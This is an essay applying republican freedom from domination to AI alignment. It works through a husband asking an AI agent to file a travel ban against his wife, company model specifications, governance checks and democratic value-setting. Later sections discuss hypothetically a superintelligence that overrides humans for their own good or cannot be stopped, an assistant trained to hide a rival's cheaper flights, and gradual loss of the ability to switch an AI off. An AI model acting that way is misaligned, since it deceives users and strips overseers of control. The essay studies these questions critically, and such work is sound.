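The Saudi government's app Absher let a man use his phone to grant or withdraw a female dependant's permission to travel, and could text him when she used her passport. An AI agent, which carries out tasks as well as answering questions, could do more. For example, a husband in a country where the law lets him bar his wife from travelling could ask an agent to search the family's email for tickets and, whenever it finds one, file for a ban.

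He already meets Pettit's three conditions for domination, which *Digital Domination* (2025) uses as the basis for a republican argument about AI. The agent would make his power more effective, because she could no longer count on him not noticing.

*Pluralistic alignment* means designing AI systems to reflect or accommodate many people's differing values instead of one averaged set. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three forms of it in 2024, which Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, summarise:

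- In *Overton pluralism*, a model presents the range of reasonable answers.
- In *distributional pluralism*, a model's answers vary in the same proportions as opinions in a population.
- In *steerable pluralism*, people can set a model to adopt a particular outlook.

Presenting a range of answers works well when someone asks a question. If the wife asks whether Islam requires her to obey, a model can explain both the classical jurists' view and Amina Wadud's. But the husband wants an agent to file for the ban, and it must either do so or not.

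Matching a population's opinions suits a model that has to predict or simulate those opinions. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) describes a test of this, in which researchers asked four models 101 survey questions and checked whether naming a country moved the answers towards that country's. Matching would be absurd as a rule for agents. If three-quarters of the population approved of the husband's veto, the agent would file for a travel ban in three cases out of four, and whether a wife could travel would depend on chance as well as on her husband.

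A steerable model protects the person who steers it. The wife could set her assistant to take her side, or to remind her of her religious duties, but an assistant on her husband's account would take his side. Kazeev and Phan note that Sorensen and colleagues also allow for limits on what a pluralistic system may do. Any protection for the wife then depends on those limits.

Kazeev and Phan think the limits should come first. They want systems to aim at competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. A system may not break a limit to solve the problem better, and it should refuse if it cannot help without breaking one. These limits apply whatever the local or majority preference is. Within them, Kazeev and Phan welcome cultural variation. They say career advice that assumes everyone is an individualist is incompetent,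 because many users expect to support their parents.

They want a floor because many widely held values are harmful. Roughly 30% of adults worldwide think that physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, and large populations accept wife-beating in some circumstances. A system that copied local opinion would have to accept such views. Requiring it to follow the law would not be enough to prevent this, since hitting one's children at home is legal in more than 130 jurisdictions. Requiring it to be accurate helps more, because it can then tell parents that hitting children harms them.

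The floor would stop the agent from lying to the wife about the law or forging her signature. But the husband's request is lawful, the form contains no falsehoods, and a competent agent would file it promptly. Kazeev and Phan say that systems need not carry out every lawful request and that limits on lawful but harmful outputs remain. However, a system cannot determine whether this request is harmful by checking for accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Their discussion of unjust laws mainly covers laws that compel a system to make false statements.

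When they describe the rule of law as the absence of arbitrary power, they are describing how officials apply rules. A defender of their floor could argue that this description covers the husband's power because it is arbitrary, but officials can enforce an unpredictable husband's decisions very predictably.

Kazeev and Phan might resist adding freedom from domination to the floor, because they want every part of it to have an external benchmark. Accuracy can be checked against reality, for example, but they say values about gender roles have no such benchmark. Freedom from domination would partly meet this standard. An outsider can check whether anyone can overrule the husband, but whether anyone ought to be able to is a value judgement. Their own floor also depends on a value judgement, as they admit when they call the commitment to external benchmarks a "tradition-bound choice".

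Human rights would be a more protective minimum standard. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* reports that Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service for its first set of principles in 2023. A system that followed the Declaration's articles on travel and marriage would not file for the ban. Gabriel sees two difficulties. First, human rights mainly concern how states treat people, so it is unclear what they require of an AI system that works for a husband. Second, people agree most widely on rights not to be harmed, and those rights give a system little guidance about many requests. A list short enough for every government to accept might leave out equality in marriage. But Gabriel adds that digital technology may create new threats that call for new protections, and an agent that searches a wife's email for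 tickets seems to be such a threat.

Varshney (2024), by contrast, argues in *Decolonial AI Alignment* that a powerful company behaves like a colonial ruler when it treats its own Western morality as universally correct and leaves no room for any other. He wants companies to open their models so that communities can adapt them. For example, Jacaranda Health further trained an open model in Swahili to answer questions about health and farming in East Africa. He also wants companies to draw on knowledge that colonial rule excluded, and he uses the Hindu idea of *viśeṣa-dharma*, right and wrong that depend on the context.

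Republicans should share much of this worry, since a community that depends on a foreign company's closed model has little control over that model. But making a model open does not determine who adapts it. A charity could train one to advise pregnant women, and an association of husbands could just as easily train one to file travel bans. Appealing to Hindu thought also does not settle which Hindus a system should follow, as the dispute between Gandhi and Ambedkar shows.

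Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI systems to help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. This could easily become paternalistic, so they would let people choose their own goals. They distinguish guidance that a user has consented to from goals that experts impose on her. An assistant should therefore help the wife become more devout if she asks, which respects women like Abir in Cairo. But they want "individual users and communities" to decide, and a wife and her community may disagree. They reject satisfying every preference regardless of its merits, and they require systems to remain safe, so they could consistently refuse the husband. They would still need to explain why his goal does not count as his own flourishing.

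Under a floor against domination, an AI system would not help one adult gain or use unchecked power over another adult's basic liberties, even where local law or the local majority allows it. The system could still explain the travel law to the husband, help him ask his wife to stay, or set out the religious case for obedience. It would also have to allow for exceptions. For example, a man may want to stop his wife travelling because she has dementia. If a court gave him that authority and can revoke it, his power is not unchecked. An AI system often cannot verify such a story, so it would sometimes wrongly refuse or wrongly help. A refusal also would not stop the husband from filling in the form himself.

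### One hundred users

An invented example shows what the floor would change. Fifty married couples, thirty in Hillside and twenty in Harbour, use the same AI travel agent, which is their only practical way to book a trip abroad. The law lets a husband cancel his wife's booking but does not require the agent to help him. The company asks all 100 users whether the agent should cancel a wife's trip when her husband tells it to.

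| | Husbands in favour | Wives in favour | All in favour | All against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hillside (60 users) | 27 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 45 | 15 |
| Harbour (40 users) | 3 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 4 | 36 |
| Both (100 users) | 30 of 50 | 19 of 50 | 49 | 51 |

The company could use global averaging, which pools all the answers and applies one rule everywhere. It could instead follow the majority in each community, or follow that majority except where doing so would let one adult dominate another.

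| Rule | Hillside | Harbour | Users overruled | Wives whose trips a husband can cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global averaging | No veto | No veto | 49 | 0 |
| Local majority | Veto | No veto | 19 | 30 |
| Local majority with a floor | No veto | No veto | 49 | 0 |

Global averaging protects the wives here, but only by luck. If two Hillside wives changed their minds, 51 users would favour the veto and the agent would enforce it in both communities. All 50 wives would lose their protection, including the 20 in Harbour, where 36 of 40 users oppose the veto.

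Following local majorities overrules the fewest people, 15 in Hillside and 4 in Harbour, so a company that wanted to disappoint as few users as possible would choose it. But this count gives the same weight to a husband who cannot cancel his wife's trip as to a wife who cannot take her own. Twelve of the 15 people overruled in Hillside are wives who do not want anyone to have this power over them.

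The floor overrides the preferences of 45 people in Hillside and 4 in Harbour. The 27 Hillside husbands among them lose a power over their wives but keep full control of their own journeys. The 18 Hillside wives who favour the veto lose less than it seems, because each can still tell the agent to ask her husband before it books anything, as long as she can withdraw the instruction later. But she cannot have a rule that also binds the 12 wives who object. Some of the 18 might give the instruction only because their husbands insisted, and the agent could not easily tell. It would help if a wife could withdraw the instruction without the agent notifying her husband.

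So far the floor gives the same result as global averaging. They differ on questions that involve no power over anyone. Suppose the company also asks whether the agent should suggest talking to relatives before booking a trip, and 50 of the 60 Hillside users say yes, but only 6 of the 40 Harbour users do. Since 56 users are in favour, global averaging would give everyone the suggestion. It would overrule 44 people, 34 of them in Harbour. If the company follows local majorities, only Hillside gets the suggestion, and 16 people are overruled (10 in Hillside and 6 in Harbour). The floor doesn't change this local result, because anyone can ignore a suggestion.

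These votes do not prove that the floor is right, so the company would have to defend it with arguments about domination. Nearly half the users disagree with the floor, including 19 wives, and people in Hillside could fairly say that an outside company has overruled their community. They might switch to a local agent that does cancel trips.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Faithfulness to intent is the foundation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises supporting human agency as strengthening people's ability to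 understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms.

Both spouses can appeal to these values. The wife can say that a travel ban destroys her ability to act for herself and that she is the person it affects most. Her husband can say that he is the user, that his intent is clear, and that the social norms where he lives support him. To decide between them, a model would have to rely on OpenAI's firm limits and its own judgement. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the old and new versions in detail and finds them philosophically and practically similar. He criticises many of the new examples because their answers are obvious for several reasons at once, so they do not teach a model or a reader what to do in difficult cases. The husband's request would be a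 better example because its answer is less obvious.

OpenAI is wary of making moral judgements for everyone. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which it published before the update, says that models should follow a chain of command even when some people disagree with the result. If OpenAI trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, the document says, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Gabriel has a similar worry about imposing one doctrine. But OpenAI already makes some moral judgements for everyone by setting limits that no user can override, and it has to decide whether these judgements should include one about controlling other adults.

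The 2025 versions of the Model Spec said that humanity should control how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped, and that OpenAI would not allow anyone to use its models to undermine human autonomy or participation in civic life. A travel ban undermines one woman's autonomy, but these passages on concentrated power seem to be about larger threats, such as mass manipulation.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) replaced the principles of 2023. On agency, it asks Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about matters within their own lives and purview. That seems to favour the wife, since the journey is hers, though a defender of the travel law would say the journey falls within her husband's purview. On pluralism, it asks Claude to act in ways that people from many traditions could reasonably accept, and to avoid flattening the world's diversity. This differs from following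 the local majority, because the 12 wives in Hillside who object are among the people who would have to find the result acceptable.

Anthropic asks its AI model, Claude, to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if the request comes from Anthropic. It reasons that people who seized power in the past needed many others, such as soldiers and officials, to cooperate, and that AI could make this cooperation unnecessary. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider how someone gained it, whether it is open or secret, and whether courts, elections or a free press can hold it to account. Anthropic also says Claude can support such checks even if the law does not require them.

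A republican could use all of this against the husband. Nobody can hold him to account, and by Anthropic's reasoning that would be a concern even though the law requires no check on him. But Anthropic is writing about governments, elections and large companies, not households. Neither company presents its document as a theory of freedom from domination, and reading one into it would go beyond the text. The simplest way to learn what either document means for the wife would be to give the companies' models her husband's request, in Persian and in English, and see whether they file it.

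## Checking the power of those who set an AI's values

Suppose the husband makes his request and the model refuses to file the ban. His wife can travel, but only because a company on another continent trained the model to refuse. The company could retrain it after a change of owner or a quarrel with her government, and she could do nothing about it. In the example of Hillside and Harbour, the floor protects thirty Hillside wives from their husbands' veto, but it also leaves them dependent on the company that runs the travel agent. Much like a husband who has always been kind, that company lets them travel but could stop doing so.

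Gabriel's search for fair principles does not remove this difficulty. Bashir, in *some notes on value alignment*, points out that Gabriel says little about who would control the procedures for choosing the principles, or who would put the principles into practice. Bashir thinks the approach would work if the people in charge were fairly benign and wanted to do the right thing, but republicans do not want anyone's freedom to depend on whether those in charge are benign.

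### Developers and users

An AI company clearly meets the first of Pettit's three conditions for domination, the capacity to interfere. It could misrepresent people's options by training its assistant to leave a rival's cheaper flights out of its answers, or to describe one candidate's policies a little less fairly than another's. The choices at stake include how people vote, work and manage their money. (An assistant that refuses to write a rude limerick also has power over a choice, but one about as important as where a dinner guest sits.)

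How far a company can do this without consequences depends on the law and competition. Consumer law forbids some kinds of deception, but it can't be enforced until someone notices them, and a traveller who sees three flights does not know that the assistant left out a fourth.

In *Digital Domination*, Matthew Hamilton argues that looking only for interference misses much of this power. Studies disagree about whether social media feeds radicalise people, so someone who counts only interference has to wait for the answer before objecting to the feeds. Hamilton argues that a company that can quietly promote or bury political posts already dominates its users if they cannot hold it to account. By the same reasoning, an AI assistant can be an instrument of domination even if it has answered fairly so far.

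*Digital Domination* gives the example of a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that advertisements will not give away the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he changes his behaviour because of what the advertising system might do, a little like a slave who humours his master. The example is weaker than it looks, because Hamilton explains that interference is unjust only when it is a more or less intentional attempt to worsen someone's choices. A passenger who unknowingly takes your favourite seat on the Metro interferes with your plans but does you no injustice. An advertising system that spoils a proposal also does so unintentionally. TikTok is a better example, because American lawmakers feared that its Chinese owner might deliberately promote or hide content.

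Hamilton also describes the case of Victor Miller, who ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024 and promised to let a bot built on ChatGPT make his decisions. OpenAI cut off his access. Hamilton says this removed a potential candidate from the ballot, but that overstates what happened, since Miller's name stayed on the ballot and he lost. Still, a private company decided what kind of campaign he could run, and Cheyenne's voters had no say in that.

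Hamilton argues that companies should explain their recommendations and make them easy for users to override, and that governments should create institutions where people can contest what an algorithm does by appealing to a human or to another automated system. Since the companies operate across borders, he wants supranational institutions like the European Union to set these up. User controls help, but a company can usually withdraw them. A supranational regulator could prevent that, though most citizens have less influence over such a body than over their own parliament.

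Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public shows who can overrule the people who run one of these companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything shareholders decide, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined. Anthropic told investors that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees include former US Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, elects a majority of the board.

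The trust checks the founders, because they do not choose most of the directors. It may also help users, since investors who wanted higher profits could not vote to weaken the model's safeguards. But users elect neither the founders nor the trustees. They are like the niece whose uncle had to answer to the other village elders, while nobody in her position could check the elders. Giving every share an equal vote would not have changed this, because most users own no shares.

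### Governments and users

A government can restrain a company, but it can also use the company to control people. *Digital Domination* describes how Myanmar's military used Facebook to incite hatred against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and how Elon Musk agreed to Turkish demands to censor posts on X before an election. Governments could do something similar with AI assistants, and it would be harder to detect because an assistant's answer looks complete whatever it omits, while a censored newspaper sometimes has a blank column. A government could also order companies to make their AI agents file any travel ban a husband requests against his wife.

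On Pettit's later account, a government does not dominate its citizens if they control how it uses its power. A published law about AI might meet this standard if courts can review it and voters can replace the people who passed it. A minister's private order to a chief executive does not meet it, even in a democracy, because citizens cannot contest an order they don't know about.

### Should people vote on an AI's values?

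If a few people now choose values for everyone, one remedy is to let everyone affected take part in the choice. Andre Steingrüber and Kevin Baum test the case for this in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, where they compare democratic approaches with ones that defer to experts in ethics. Since they think a model's limits are more likely to coerce users than to claim authority over them, they regard coercion as the more promising argument for democracy. To make it work, democrats would have to establish four claims:

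1. An AI's limits can really coerce its users.
2. This coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic decision would justify it.
4. Experts could not prevent or justify the coercion in some other way.

Steingrüber and Baum find problems with all of them. If an assistant refuses to buy meat but its user can easily buy it himself or with another assistant, the refusal coerces him no more than a vegan supermarket does. Democrats argue that nobody can be certain which morality is correct, but they have to explain why they are confident that coercion is wrong. A vote needs rules about who takes part and how, and people who reasonably reject those rules can reject the result. The values that everyone accepts may also be too few to guide a model. Experts could also avoid coercion by making sure that people always have several models with different values to choose from.

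Another argument is that a crowd may judge better than a few experts. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if 101 people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if each has only a 40% chance, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time. Voters also influence one another, so their votes are not fully independent. If some Hillside husbands told their wives how to answer the company's question, the community's 45 votes for the veto would reflect the judgement of far fewer than 45 people.

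Steingrüber and Baum conclude that combining expert judgement with public participation may work best, with safeguards against any one AI becoming unavoidable. This seems right, but the wife also needs a way to appeal if she loses a vote. Voting gives the majority some control over the company, and the majority may side with her husband. In the example of the 100 users, two wives could impose the veto on all fifty by changing their minds.

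### What it costs to switch

Companies can reply that users who dislike a model's values are free to use another. This is a good reply when switching is easy. Someone who only asks a chatbot for recipes can change to a competitor in a few minutes.

A bookkeeper might have three years of client records and instructions stored in one AI assistant. Moving them would take her 40 hours, and her time is worth $50 an hour, so switching would cost her $2,000. The company that runs the assistant can raise its prices or weaken her privacy, and she will stay as long as she loses less than $2,000 from the change. If the law required the company to give her the records in a form its competitors could read, and moving them then took two hours, switching would cost only $100 and the company would have little power over her.

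Other obstacles to leaving are harder to reduce. An employee usually has to use the assistant her employer bought. Google collects data through email and online storage, so *Digital Domination* concludes that someone who wanted to avoid advertisements based on that data would have to give up most of the internet, even for work. Hamilton adds that people who leave a platform still live under politicians whom its remaining users help elect.

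The wife cannot cancel the subscription, because the assistant belongs to her husband. Competition may even make her less safe, because if one model refuses to file the ban, he can try others until one files it. Variety among models therefore protects users from developers but weakens protection for the people those users want to control. The law could require every company's models to refuse to help one adult dominate another, while companies could still offer variety in most things, such as religious outlook or career advice. But nobody could escape a mistake in such a law by switching models, so lawmakers would need stricter checks on their power than any single company does.

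### A benevolent superintelligence

So far the people who train or regulate an AI system have been the possible masters, and the system has been their tool. Hamilton discusses the philosophers Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who think algorithms cannot dominate anyone because they have no will. They also argue that government by algorithm could reduce domination because it would leave officials less discretion, provided citizens can contest the results. The claim that algorithms cannot dominate is plausible for a program that scores loan applications, where the bank holds the power, but less plausible for an AI system that pursues its own goals and is far more intelligent than any human.

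*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies Pettit's argument about the kind master to superintelligent AI. Many researchers who worry about superintelligence try to ensure that it would care about people. Sparrow thinks people would be unfree even if these researchers succeeded, just as a pet with a kind owner is still in the owner's power.

Sparrow does not think we would be free if a superintelligent AI interfered only in our interests, since a benevolent dictator does that too. Nor would it be enough for the AI to ask what we wanted and do it. Citizens can overthrow a government that stops listening, but most people who write about superintelligence assume it could defeat any attempt to limit its power. Even if engineers gave it a permanent desire to serve humanity, Sparrow argues, it could still harm us if it wanted to, so we would remain at its mercy. We would be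 free only if it could not act against our interests, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, we should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) objects that the same argument would give people a reason to hope that God does not exist, since nobody could overthrow God either. He thinks we should want a great deal of freedom, but not so much that nobody could stop us from doing something terrible. In his example, a humanity corrupted by luxury decides to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten it. Luck thinks a superintelligence that stopped the attack against our will would be better than one that had to allow it. He also cites Anca Gheaus's view that parents should have some unchecked power over their children, because removing it would deprive the children of care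 and intimacy.

Luck is right that preventing an atrocity can matter more than freedom from domination. The comparison with God is less convincing, because many believers accept God's power for reasons that do not extend to a machine. For Na'ini and Wadud, only God may rule without answering to anyone, so an AI that did so would usurp God's place. Luck also assumes in his example that the AI interferes only when it should. People living under a real AI of this kind would have to trust that it did, and Luck himself is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would deserve that trust.

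A more promising reply to Sparrow is that people could use very capable AI and keep the power to stop it. They would be like the drinker who controlled the terms on which his friend held the key to the drinks cupboard. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) explains why this is demanding. Central banks can make independent decisions without dominating people, partly because legislators can change a bank's mandate and occasionally do. A legal right to override a superintelligent system would be worth little if people could not use it in practice. Reforming institutions may not solve this, because the domination comes from the gap in ability, not from the institution's design.

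Practical control can also disappear gradually, without any superintelligence. Suppose a city lets an AI system decide where to send ambulances and keeps the right to switch it off. In the first year, the human dispatchers could take over again the same afternoon. Fifteen years later, they have retired and the hospitals have arranged their shifts around the system. The council can still legally switch it off, but patients would die if it did. The city's original consent was real, but the city can no longer safely withdraw it, like the elderly nun who has no savings to live on outside her convent. To stay in control, the city would have to keep training dispatchers and regularly let them run the service, even if the AI did the job better.

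### The dispute of November 2026

AI executives argued publicly about such handovers in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view say, for example, that people should drive far less once evidence shows that self-driving cars are safer. Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." Amodei had also said that humans should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

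Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future, though neither he nor Wang named Anthropic.

Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that he said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without substantially changing what they build. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his post did not address his earlier remarks on the topic, and Axios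 stood by its report.

Judging by these statements, the three executives agree that AI should not govern people. But governing and completing a task can be hard to separate. Each time the ambulance system sends out a vehicle, it completes a task and also decides whose emergency comes first. A republican would ask whether the city's residents can change those priorities and take the work back. It also matters which humans stay in control, because if a few executives controlled an AI that controlled everything else, nearly everyone would be dominated even though humans were in charge.

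### Who can contest a decision?

The available checks on AI companies differ in who can use them and what they can change.

| Check | Who can use it | Effect on a company's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Published specification | Anyone who reads it | Exposes broken promises, but the company can rewrite it |
| Public input | People the company consults | Suggests changes that the company can decline |
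| Outside audit | Auditors with access to the model | Reveals hidden conduct, but someone else must act on it |
| Law | Regulators, courts and people with a right to sue | Can force the company to reverse the decision |
| Choice among models | Customers who can afford to leave | Costs the company money, but does not help those who stay |

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that a core reason for the Model Spec is access to AI that more people can understand and help shape. Publishing the Spec lets a journalist compare what the company promised with what its models do. But OpenAI still writes the document and sets the limits within which other businesses and users can direct its models, as Newsroom America reports.

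OpenAI has also asked the public for advice. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, who each ranked four possible answers to prompts on sensitive subjects. An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political or sexual content and about criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

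The 80% figure is weak evidence that the public endorses the Model Spec. OpenAI chose the prompts, and participants had to read English and never saw the document. The model that applied it had also learned from data about human preferences, which may have brought its rankings closer to people's. OpenAI acknowledges these limits and says its partly automated process may not provide enough legitimacy. It adopted some of the resulting proposals and rejected or postponed others, without asking participants whether the final versions reflected their views. The survey probably improved the document but gave participants no power over OpenAI.

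Auditors could find the flight that an assistant left out by running thousands of searches and comparing the results. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, and the European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking the rules. The Act also lets people challenge a platform's decision to remove their posts or suspend their accounts.

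Of the five checks, only law can force a company to change a decision for the sake of one person who objects. But the wife in Tehran lives under a law that gives her husband his veto. A foreign company's rule may protect her better than her own government does, although she has no say in either. Regulators in Brussels could hold the company to its rule, but she cannot vote for the politicians who appoint them.

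An independent appeals board might give her some say. Facebook created one, and users in any country can appeal to it. The board's rulings on particular posts bind the company, but its advice on policy does not. In 2025 the board criticised the company for changing its rules on hateful speech too hastily. A similar board for AI agents could order a company to stop its agent from filing travel bans against a woman who complained. The board would have to accept complaints from people who are not customers, and the company would have to have no power to dismiss its members or overrule them.
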